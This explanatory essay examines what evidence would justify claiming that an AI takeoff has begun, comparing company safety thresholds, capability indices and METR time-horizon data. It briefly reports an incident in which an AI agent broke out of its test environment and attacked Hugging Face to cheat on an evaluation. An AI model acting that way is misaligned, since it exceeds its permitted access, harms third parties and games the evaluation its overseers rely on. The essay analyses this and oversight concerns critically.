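# What evidence would justify a public claim that an AI takeoff has begun

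## Takeoff, recursive self-improvement and how AI research is done

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI. Accounts of the idea usually start with a paragraph by the statistician I. J. Good in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that this machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would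 build it in the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge quotes both remarks in *The coming technological singularity*.

Part of this argument is true by definition, since a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats engineers at designing machines. But the definition doesn't settle how fast the machines would improve. Each new machine might take longer to design than the one before it, or improve on it by less, and then the series would slow down instead of exploding. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have since questioned Good's word "unquestionably".

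Good also started from a later point than people do now, since he assumed that an ultraintelligent machine already existed. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a more gradual start. The report came out of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. In the scenarios that troubled participants most, AI systems take over a growing share of AI research until they run all of it. Such a takeoff could begin well before anything ultraintelligent exists, and nobody could point to one machine as its start, so people would have to infer it from measurements.

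### The terms

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build better ones. According to the Associated Press' *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), some companies count any contribution by AI to the next model as RSI, while others count only a fully autonomous process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the AP that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, so RSI in the broader sense is not new. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the stricter definition, a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says the company had not reached that point.

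AI research automation is the share of AI development work, including engineering, that AI systems do. Much of the literature calls AI development work "AI R&D". A high share does not by itself amount to a takeoff, because it doesn't measure how fast the work goes.

Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise what a researcher or engineer produces in a given time. An engineer who uses AI tools to finish four days' work in one day has an uplift of 4. The acceleration factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. If models gained 10 points on some scale in 2024 and now gain 20 a year, the acceleration factor is 2 relative to 2024.

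People easily confuse researchers' productivity with the overall pace of AI progress. The two can differ widely because research requires computing power as well as researchers' time. Ajeya Cotra (2026) roughly estimates the gap in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, which she wrote in a personal capacity rather than for her employer, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In her deliberately simple model, AI would have to make researchers roughly four to nine times as productive to double the overall pace of progress. A laboratory whose staff report large productivity gains may therefore be improving its models only somewhat faster than before.

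In a takeoff, the acceleration factor keeps rising, say from 2 to 3 to 5, and AI's own contribution drives the increase. A factor above 1 is not enough, because progress could jump to twice its old rate and stay there. A very quick takeoff is called a "fast takeoff" or "FOOM". The preface to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a sceptic's essay, describes the expectation of such a takeoff as widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs.

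### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Anthropic divides the work of building one into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Toner and colleagues distinguish research engineers from research scientists in nearly the same way, but add that the two jobs overlap.

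AI research starts when a researcher suspects that a change to the network's design, the training data or the training procedure would give a better model for the same money. Big ideas of this kind, such as the Transformer design that all current frontier models use, are rare, and Anthropic thinks they arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI systems now propose experiments too, but people mostly choose the questions.

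The next step is writing the code, and AI systems now do most of this at the leading laboratories. Anthropic attributed more than 80 percent of the code it was merging in May 2026 to its model, Claude. The engineer states a goal and reviews the code the AI produces.

Researchers then test their ideas, usually on small models, because a full training run costs too much to repeat for every idea. A change that works gives the same capability for less computing power, and Anthropic has sometimes called such gains "compute multipliers". AI agents, meaning models that run programs and take many steps on their own, can now handle much of this stage. In a demonstration published in April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own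 performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

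Every experiment also uses chips that the laboratory could have used for something else, such as the final training run or serving customers. Toner and colleagues list dividing up the chips among the scientist's research tasks. They suggest tracking how much computing power a company gives to experiments that AI systems designed, as a sign of how far its leaders trust those systems' judgment.

The training run has two main parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Someone has to build those tasks. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border buyout, for which an expert sets up a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. According to the post, laboratories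 buy such "environments" by the thousand. AI agents now help to make them. One company employee told the CSET workshop that he was generating around a thousand with internal tools, far more than he could have created himself.

Agents also help keep training running. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the responsible setting in about two hours. The company says this would normally take two to three days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (the running of finished models).

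Staff then evaluate the model by testing it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, and checking it for dangerous abilities, often with other models as graders. After that, somebody has to decide what to do with it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still choose the research goals, decide which findings deserve follow-up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

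One could object that people still do the most important part of research, which is choosing the right problems. Anthropic answers that most progress is incremental, so a laboratory gains a great deal when each researcher can direct many experiments at once. That seems right, but it supports a speed-up limited by the number of good decisions people can make in a week. Anthropic points to early signs that Claude's research judgment is improving, but concedes that it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the judgment needed to choose the right problems.

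### The feedback loop

An AI laboratory gives a finished model to its own researchers, often before releasing it to the public. The model helps them write code faster and run more experiments, which lead to more improvements. With those improvements, the next model arrives sooner or performs better than it otherwise would have, and it takes over a little more of the work in the next round. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described the worry to the AP, saying that the more of the research AI does, the faster the research gets, because AI works so much more quickly than people.

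Each round of self-improvement won't necessarily be quicker than the last. Computing power limits the number of experiments, and improvements get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Speeding up one stage can also shift the bottleneck to another, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. This happened at Anthropic when Claude began producing so much code that human review became a bottleneck.

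Toner and colleagues sketch four ways the loop could go:

- In an explosion, AI systems take on ever more of the work, and the boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20 percent to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond.
- In a fizzle, automation spreads in the same way, but research yields too little for the gains to keep compounding, and capabilities level off early.
- Under Amdahl's law, AI systems never manage some tasks, such as devising whole research programmes, and those tasks set the pace.
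- In an "expanding pie", further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution, so people stay central even if progress is very fast.

Early on, all four could look much alike, with more automation and some speed-up. Toner and colleagues similarly point out that if no bottleneck has appeared yet, observers cannot easily tell whether none exists or whether one exists but has not yet slowed progress. The mathematics of the loop gives some ways to test this.

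### The position in late 2026

By late 2026 the leading laboratories were saying that AI sped up their research but that full self-improvement had not arrived. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic reported that Claude led about a quarter of its AI development work in August but did none of the measured work fully autonomously, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported METR's November 5 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had analysed the company's internal data over about 11 weeks, and its researchers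 thought AI was much of the reason for the increase. The estimate has wide uncertainty; Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Later in November, Anthropic determined that it had met the acceleration threshold in its own safety policy.

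### Why a public claim has consequences

A company that has written such a threshold into its policy takes on duties when it declares the threshold met. Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that the transparency laws then in force did not focus on signs of research automation, so outsiders, including lawmakers, depended almost entirely on what companies chose to publish. A credible claim of takeoff would strengthen the case for compulsory disclosure, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has already urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

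METR published its report two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, in an offering for which the company sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). invertedpassion warns that a company about to go public has an interest in showing acceleration. This is a fair reason to check the figures, but such a company also has a reason to understate its progress, because reports of runaway progress invite regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on September 12 for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief scientist also hoped for a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

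Anthropic writes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The start of a takeoff is an obvious candidate for the trigger. After METR's report, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*).

A false alarm would do harm. Developers who stopped because of it could lose their lead to the least cautious competitor, which Anthropic thinks might leave everyone less safe, and the medical and scientific benefits of better AI would come later. People would also be less likely to believe the next warning. Forecasts in this field have been too early, beginning with Good's prediction of when an ultraintelligent machine would be built.

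A late alarm leaves less time to prepare. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models that fit many years of progress at the current rate into months. Toner and colleagues worry that this could happen inside companies with few visible effects outside, while human oversight of the research declines. Something like a late alarm may already have happened on a small scale. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, almost four months later. If the pace of progress doubled, four months would bring as much progress as eight months did before.

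## Deciding exactly what is being claimed

People who warn of a takeoff too early and people who warn of it too late may mean different things by "takeoff has begun". Some listeners take the phrase to mean that AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, which is true. Others take it to mean that economic growth has departed from its historical trend, which can't be shown by records of who wrote the code. The phrase can express at least six claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

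### Six claims

1. AI researchers use AI for a large part of their work. This would be false if laboratories' records showed that people still wrote most of the code and ran most of the experiments, or that they threw away most of what the AI systems produced.
2. AI makes researchers more productive. This would be false if researchers took as long over comparable tasks with AI as without it, counting the time they spend checking its output. It would also be false if they produced more code but no more useful results.
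3. AI progress has sped up. This would be false if models' yearly gains on a fixed scale still lay within the range of earlier years. A speed-up that appeared on one scale and vanished on other reasonable ones would also count against it.
4. AI is the main cause of the speed-up. This would be false if extra chips, money and staff explained most of it, or if developers who made little use of AI had sped up just as much.
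5. The speed-up compounds, and would go on doing so without further growth in outside inputs such as chips, money and staff. This would be false if progress moved to a faster pace and stayed there, or if it accelerated only in step with the supply of chips.
6. The wider economy has changed pace. This would be false if output, productivity and investment still followed their earlier trends.

One company's records could settle whether its researchers use AI. Showing that AI makes them more productive requires comparing work done with and without it, and showing that the pace of progress has changed requires scores for many models over several years. To name AI as the main cause, someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without it, which nobody can observe. Compounding takes even longer to establish, because a single jump looks the same whether or not another will follow. Economic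 statistics arrive late and mix the effects of AI with those of everything else in the economy.

The list ranks the claims by difficulty, but good evidence for one claim doesn't establish the ones above it on the list. AI progress could speed up because companies bought more chips, even if AI had made nobody more productive. The economy could grow faster because businesses adopted existing models, with no change in the pace of AI research. And progress could compound inside a few companies for some time while the rest of the economy looked ordinary.

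Takeoff in the strict sense begins when AI progress starts to compound, which can be later than the point where AI has clearly made progress faster. Cotra gives a reason to distinguish the two. When AI speeds up research, researchers also use up the easy improvements sooner, and each new one takes more work to find. AI's help then has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. A laboratory's AI systems could therefore contribute more every quarter while its models improved at a steady rate, which would be an important change in how people do research but not a takeoff.

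### What people have declared so far

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known declaration that an AI takeoff has begun in June 2025. His essay *The Gentle Singularity* opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return, so taken literally, Altman was claiming that the takeoff had begun and nobody could reverse it.

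Altman asserts a takeoff in the essay's first line, but the rest of the essay offers informal evidence of higher productivity, which supports a much weaker claim. He writes that scientists already report being two or three times as productive as they were before AI. He doesn't say how many scientists, how they measured it, or whether any of them worked on AI. He adds that doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month would obviously change the rate of progress, but he presents this as a possibility. He calls the situation a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and concedes that it differs from an AI system rewriting its own code with full autonomy.

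Altman also mentions a loop in which revenue from AI pays for more data centres, which run more AI. This could well accelerate progress, but it works through money and chips, so anyone who wants to show that advances in AI research are speeding up further research has to subtract its contribution first.

People argued about the statement at once. Fortune (2025) suggested that new research might prove Altman right, since AI had begun to modify and improve its own code. Such research can show that a system can improve itself, but the claim of a takeoff also depends on each improvement making the next one larger or quicker, which the research doesn't show.

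Altman went further in July 2026. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." As support, he recalled that a decade earlier superintelligent AI had been a distant dream for him and his colleagues, and said he was now thinking about what comes after it. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances. These included an incident the week before, in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

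Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, answered that the models had been pursuing a task people gave them, had not set their own goals, and had not stopped OpenAI from shutting them down. That is a fair reply to a claim about machine independence. The incident has a more basic defect as evidence of takeoff because it gives no information about the pace of AI research. Models could break out of a sandbox whether progress was fast or slow.

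Altman's defence, from his 2025 essay, is that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that life feels fairly normal to the people living through it. If that is right, anyone who waits for an unmistakable break will wait too long. But as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, people could then treat every new capability as a sign that the transformation had arrived. Altman's claim needs some observation that would count against it, and he hasn't named one.

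Other announcements sound similar but make a different claim. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, so OpenAI was claiming a level of capability. Models can reach a given level while progress is speeding up, holding steady or slowing down. OpenAI also said that Astra was its first model whose training other models had played a significant role in supervising, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This less prominent detail is more relevant, as evidence for the modest claim that AI companies use AI to build AI.

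Several companies have made roughly that modest claim in grander terms. Musk said in March 2026 that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" for his company xAI's Grok models, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). OpenAI wrote around June that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems". *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the AI education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that many observers think coding agents are still a long way from self-improvement when human engineers direct and evaluate them. Both can be true, because OpenAI's wording fits the broad sense of RSI and the observers mean the strict sense.

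Anthropic used the strict sense the same month and said, "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable." *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives the figures behind the company's warning that RSI might still come soon. Claude was writing most of the company's merged code, up from a few percent before early 2025, and engineers were shipping around eight times as much code per quarter as a few years before. The share of code measures how much Claude is used. The amount of code per engineer is closer to a measure of productivity, although it counts code and not what the code achieves. Kahn reports OpenAI's figure from September, that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers put in. That figure also describes who does the work, and doesn't show whether the models improve any faster as a result.

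The best-stated claim so far is probably Cotra's, from November 6, 2026. She started from METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, as measured by the company's own capability index (a single score that combines many benchmarks) in the year to October 2026 compared with the year before. She said AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. She also stated explicitly that compounding was an assumption, under which a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence less than a year away. Someone who disagrees with her can say which index, period or cause is wrong, but "we are in the singularity" is too vague to dispute in that way.

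### Anthropic's threshold

AI companies have had to be more exact in their safety policies, because meeting a definition there triggers duties. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, the company's models can cross the threshold for automated research in two ways. The first is to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second, which matters most for a claim about takeoff, is to bring about a "dramatic acceleration".

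Anthropic counts an acceleration as dramatic when it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate, which means two years of baseline progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these make a ninefold gain in what Anthropic calls effective scale. Double that rate would be an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold gain. Gains multiply from year to year, so the logarithm of the yearly gain measures the rate of progress. By that measure, an 18-fold year is only about 1.3 times as fast as a ninefold one (log 18 / log 9).

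The new rate has to be double two separate baselines: the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, and the rate it would expect now without such help. Suppose models gained at most 10 points a year before AI helped, and without AI the pace would since have fallen to 5. If AI keeps it at 10, AI has doubled the expected pace, but progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic would not count this. It explains in the July changelog that whatever is slowing progress might keep cancelling out AI's contribution, so there would be little reason to expect acceleration. Now suppose extra chips alone would have raised the pace to 16, and the actual pace is 20. This fails too, because 20 is double the old record but only 1.25 times the expected rate.

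Anthropic sets a lower standard for showing the cause. It must be "plausible" that the doubling is substantially due to automating research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

So Anthropic could correctly declare this threshold met before progress had doubled, if it expected a doubling, and without showing that AI was the main cause. That is sensible for a safety rule, which should take effect before the danger does. But a reporter who then writes that takeoff has begun is making a much stronger claim than Anthropic had to establish.

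Anthropic has also changed the wording repeatedly. It first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised this threshold in April and again in July. The threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". Cotra reports that four months after the July revision, the company stated in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The July revision made the threshold harder to meet by ruling out a steady or slowing pace, which should ease suspicion about the timing of the change. Anyone who cites the threshold should still give the version number.

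### OpenAI's thresholds and goals

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A claim that a model has reached the "High" level is purely about productivity. It means that the model's effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024.

OpenAI reserves the "Critical" level for fully automated AI research and gives two indicators of it, either of which is enough. The leading indicator is an agent that does a research scientist's work better than any person. The lagging indicator is a model that produces a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies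 that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024.

The May 2026 forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's threshold would be reached too late. At five times the 2024 pace, six months would bring two and a half years' worth of progress, and the post estimates a total of around three years' worth before the threshold is reached. It also objects that OpenAI never defined "generational improvement" or "several months", and that outside evaluators had checked GPT-5.5 for every tracked risk except self-improvement. It proposes instead a halt once models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by an independent body.

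The complaint about lateness is only partly fair, because the leading indicator could provide a warning well before anyone measured a fivefold pace. A fivefold pace is also much harder than a twofold one to mistake for ordinary variation between years. The complaint about vagueness seems right, because two people with the same data could disagree over whether one release was a generation ahead of another, and the framework includes no way to settle it.

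The consequences of crossing the threshold may explain some of the difference between the companies, since a company that has promised to stop has good reason to set a high threshold. OpenAI promises to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Once Anthropic crosses its threshold, it must get an outside review if it redacts a risk report so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. It promises to delay development only in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

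OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it is rewriting its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the current document no longer fits the systems it is building. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI was still applying version 2's definition of a Critical cybersecurity risk word for word, so version 2 remains the text to quote until OpenAI publishes a successor.

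OpenAI's research goals are capability milestones, which are separate from the question of whether a takeoff has begun. The "research intern" it announced in September can handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* says the next stage is to build an automated AI researcher and find ways for people to stay in the self-improvement loop. If a shortage of chips were holding research back, OpenAI could have both the intern and the automated researcher and still make progress at about the same pace. Meeting its March 2028 target for the automated researcher would therefore not in itself show that a takeoff had begun.

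### Google DeepMind's threshold

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for machine learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. The company revises the framework from time to time, so a claim that relies on it should also name the version.

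### Four choices that change the answer

The table compares the parts of each policy that concern the pace of progress.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2, Critical level | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Fastest rate over at least three model generations without significant AI help, and the rate expected now without it | Progress in 2024 | "Historical rates", with no dates |
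| Size of the speed-up | 2 times | 5 times | "Substantial" |
| How long it must last | No minimum | Several months | No minimum |
| Whose progress | AI capabilities, without saying whose | OpenAI's own model generations | AI progress, without saying whose |
| Observed or expected | Either | Observed | Observed |

OpenAI's baseline is the easiest to check, since 2024 is over and the models of that year are known, but 2024 may have been unusually fast or slow. Anthropic avoids this by taking the best sustained stretch on record before AI's help became significant, but someone has to decide when that was. If the chosen date is too late, the baseline already includes some acceleration from AI, and the current speed-up will look smaller than it is. METR's comparison with the previous twelve months has the same problem if AI was already contributing then.

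Anthropic requires the baseline to cover at least three model generations but sets no minimum duration for the doubled rate, which may lie in the future. One unusually good model could therefore raise the measured rate to more than double the baseline for a while, and the company would have to judge whether to count it. Under OpenAI's rule, a brief spurt would not count, but any alarm would come later.

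It matters whose progress a claim describes, because a company can speed up without the field doing so. A developer that has fallen behind can double its pace for a year by adopting what its rivals have already found. Its own figures would look like an acceleration, but the best model in the world would be no better than before. A claim about one company's takeoff can rest on that company's data, but a claim about AI in general needs figures for the whole frontier, or an argument that the company is setting the frontier.

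Suppose a leading developer's pace of progress triples and stays there for a year, and AI accounts for most of the increase. This meets Anthropic's threshold if greater acceleration also seems likely. It doesn't meet the lagging half of OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase. It probably meets Google DeepMind's, depending on what "substantially" means. If the developer only expects its pace to triple next year, Anthropic's is the only one of the three pace thresholds it could meet, and saying "takeoff has begun" would present a forecast as something that has already happened.

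## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up

To show that AI progress has sped up, researchers have to put models from several years on one scale and compare the rate of improvement before and after some date. A single benchmark rarely covers enough years, because early models score near zero, later ones get almost everything right, and only the scores in between are informative. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into a capability index, or measure how long a task a model can complete.

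### How a capability index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a public index of this kind. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, from a mix of public and internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones. The method behind them is item response theory, which exam designers use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability, θ. Each question has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from the research group that publishes the ECI, gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

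probability of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, the probability is 50 percent. Epoch AI built the index as follows:

1. It collected the results of many models on several maths benchmarks. Not every model has to take every test, provided that the tests have enough models in common.
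2. A program searched for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduced the models' right and wrong answers.
3. Only the difference θ − b matters, so the scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI took one question of middling difficulty and set its difficulty to 0 and its discrimination to 1.
4. It then stretched the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, to match the ECI.

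One point is a twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 about 14 months after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a point corresponded to roughly three weeks of progress at the time. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so it is meaningless to call a model with 150 points "15 percent better" than one with 130.

The oldest and newest models on such an index may have no test in common. They are then compared through a chain of models in between, and an error in one link shifts every score beyond it.

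### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the other method. METR hires skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks from those fields as quickly as they can. The difficulty of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape as σ above, to the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80 percent.

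Progress here is naturally measured in doublings, so going from 10 to 20 minutes counts as much as going from 2 to 4 hours.

A model's time horizon is the amount of human labour that it can replace half the time, as METR (2026) explained in a January note on the limitations of the measure. People often mistake it for the length of time the model can work alone, but the model usually finishes much sooner than a person would. A model with a two-hour horizon can also succeed reliably on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, so an employee who knows the code could be much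 quicker.

### Straight lines and curves

Models with abilities of 2, 3, 4 and 5 answer a question with difficulty 2 and discrimination 1 correctly 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent of the time. The steps in ability are equal, but the gains in the raw score shrink from 23 percentage points to 15 and then to 7. Somebody who plots raw scores would therefore conclude that progress is slowing down, even though ability is rising at a steady pace.

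Time horizons can mislead in the opposite direction. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows from 1 hour to 8 hours in one year and from 8 to 64 in the next. The second year's gain is eight times as large in hours, but each year has three doublings. A plot in hours will therefore look like an explosion even if the doubling time never changes, so anyone claiming acceleration has to state the scale. Researchers mostly use index points and doublings because earlier progress was roughly straight on both, which makes a bend easy to notice.

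Each doubling of an AI system's time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time the time it takes humans doubles. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

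This affects when we date any speed-up. METR estimates a time horizon of around 5 or 6 minutes for GPT-4o, from May 2024, and around an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. The best models were therefore crossing the easy region during much of the period when the trend appeared to steepen, so some of the steepening may come from the scale. The scale can't explain all of it, because horizons kept growing quickly well past 30 minutes.

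### Epoch AI's test of four metrics

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, its own maths index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each: a single straight line, a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for the rest), a line with at most one bend, and five smooth curves that steepen at different rates. The steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a specific date, which is a literal singularity.

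A more flexible curve can nearly always fit past data more closely, so a good fit proves little. Epoch AI instead fitted each curve to the data up to some date, used it to predict the data for the following months, and recorded the error. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead. Epoch AI also checked whether the ranking of the curves changed when it dropped individual observations, and whether the results held when it prepared the data in other ways. One of these alternative preparations corrected for companies now releasing models more often, which can look like faster progress.

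Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration relative to a straight line from 2023 onward. The best predictor across those three was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Epoch AI warns that developers changed several things within a few months of each other, including how much reinforcement learning they used and how much computing power models spent on an answer, so the term "reasoning models" partly stands for all of these changes together.

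This is good evidence that progress on these tests sped up in 2024, but much weaker evidence about whether the pace is still rising. A pair of straight lines means that progress sped up once and then held a steady pace, which is not a takeoff. But for any single metric, some of the steepening curves predicted about as well as the paired lines, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine the growth rate precisely.

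WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't aimed their recent training at those conditions. The other three metrics rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Training may have sped up progress only in those subjects. However, the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

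### METR's figures and where they stop working

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks (228, up from 170) and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives the doubling time of the best models' horizon under each set.

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
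| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both columns show a speed-up. Dividing the doubling time since 2019 by the one since 2024 gives an acceleration factor of 1.8 with the old tasks and 2.2 with the new ones. The factors differ because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. A careful organisation can therefore move an estimate across a twofold threshold just by improving its test.

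The essay *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, calculated from the new figures that time horizons were doubling about every three and a half months, or growing tenfold a year. Its author expected the pace to fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up so much of companies' computing budgets that they could no longer scale it up so quickly. Readers replied that the 80 percent horizon had jumped with the first reasoning models but already seemed to have returned to its old slope. METR describes the 50 and 80 percent trends as very similar, so the divergence may have been noise. Still, a claim of acceleration shouldn't persuade anyone if it holds only for the 50 percent horizon and not for the 80 percent one.

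By then the measurements were becoming unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that in January she expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. It later estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added that result to its page on May 8 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

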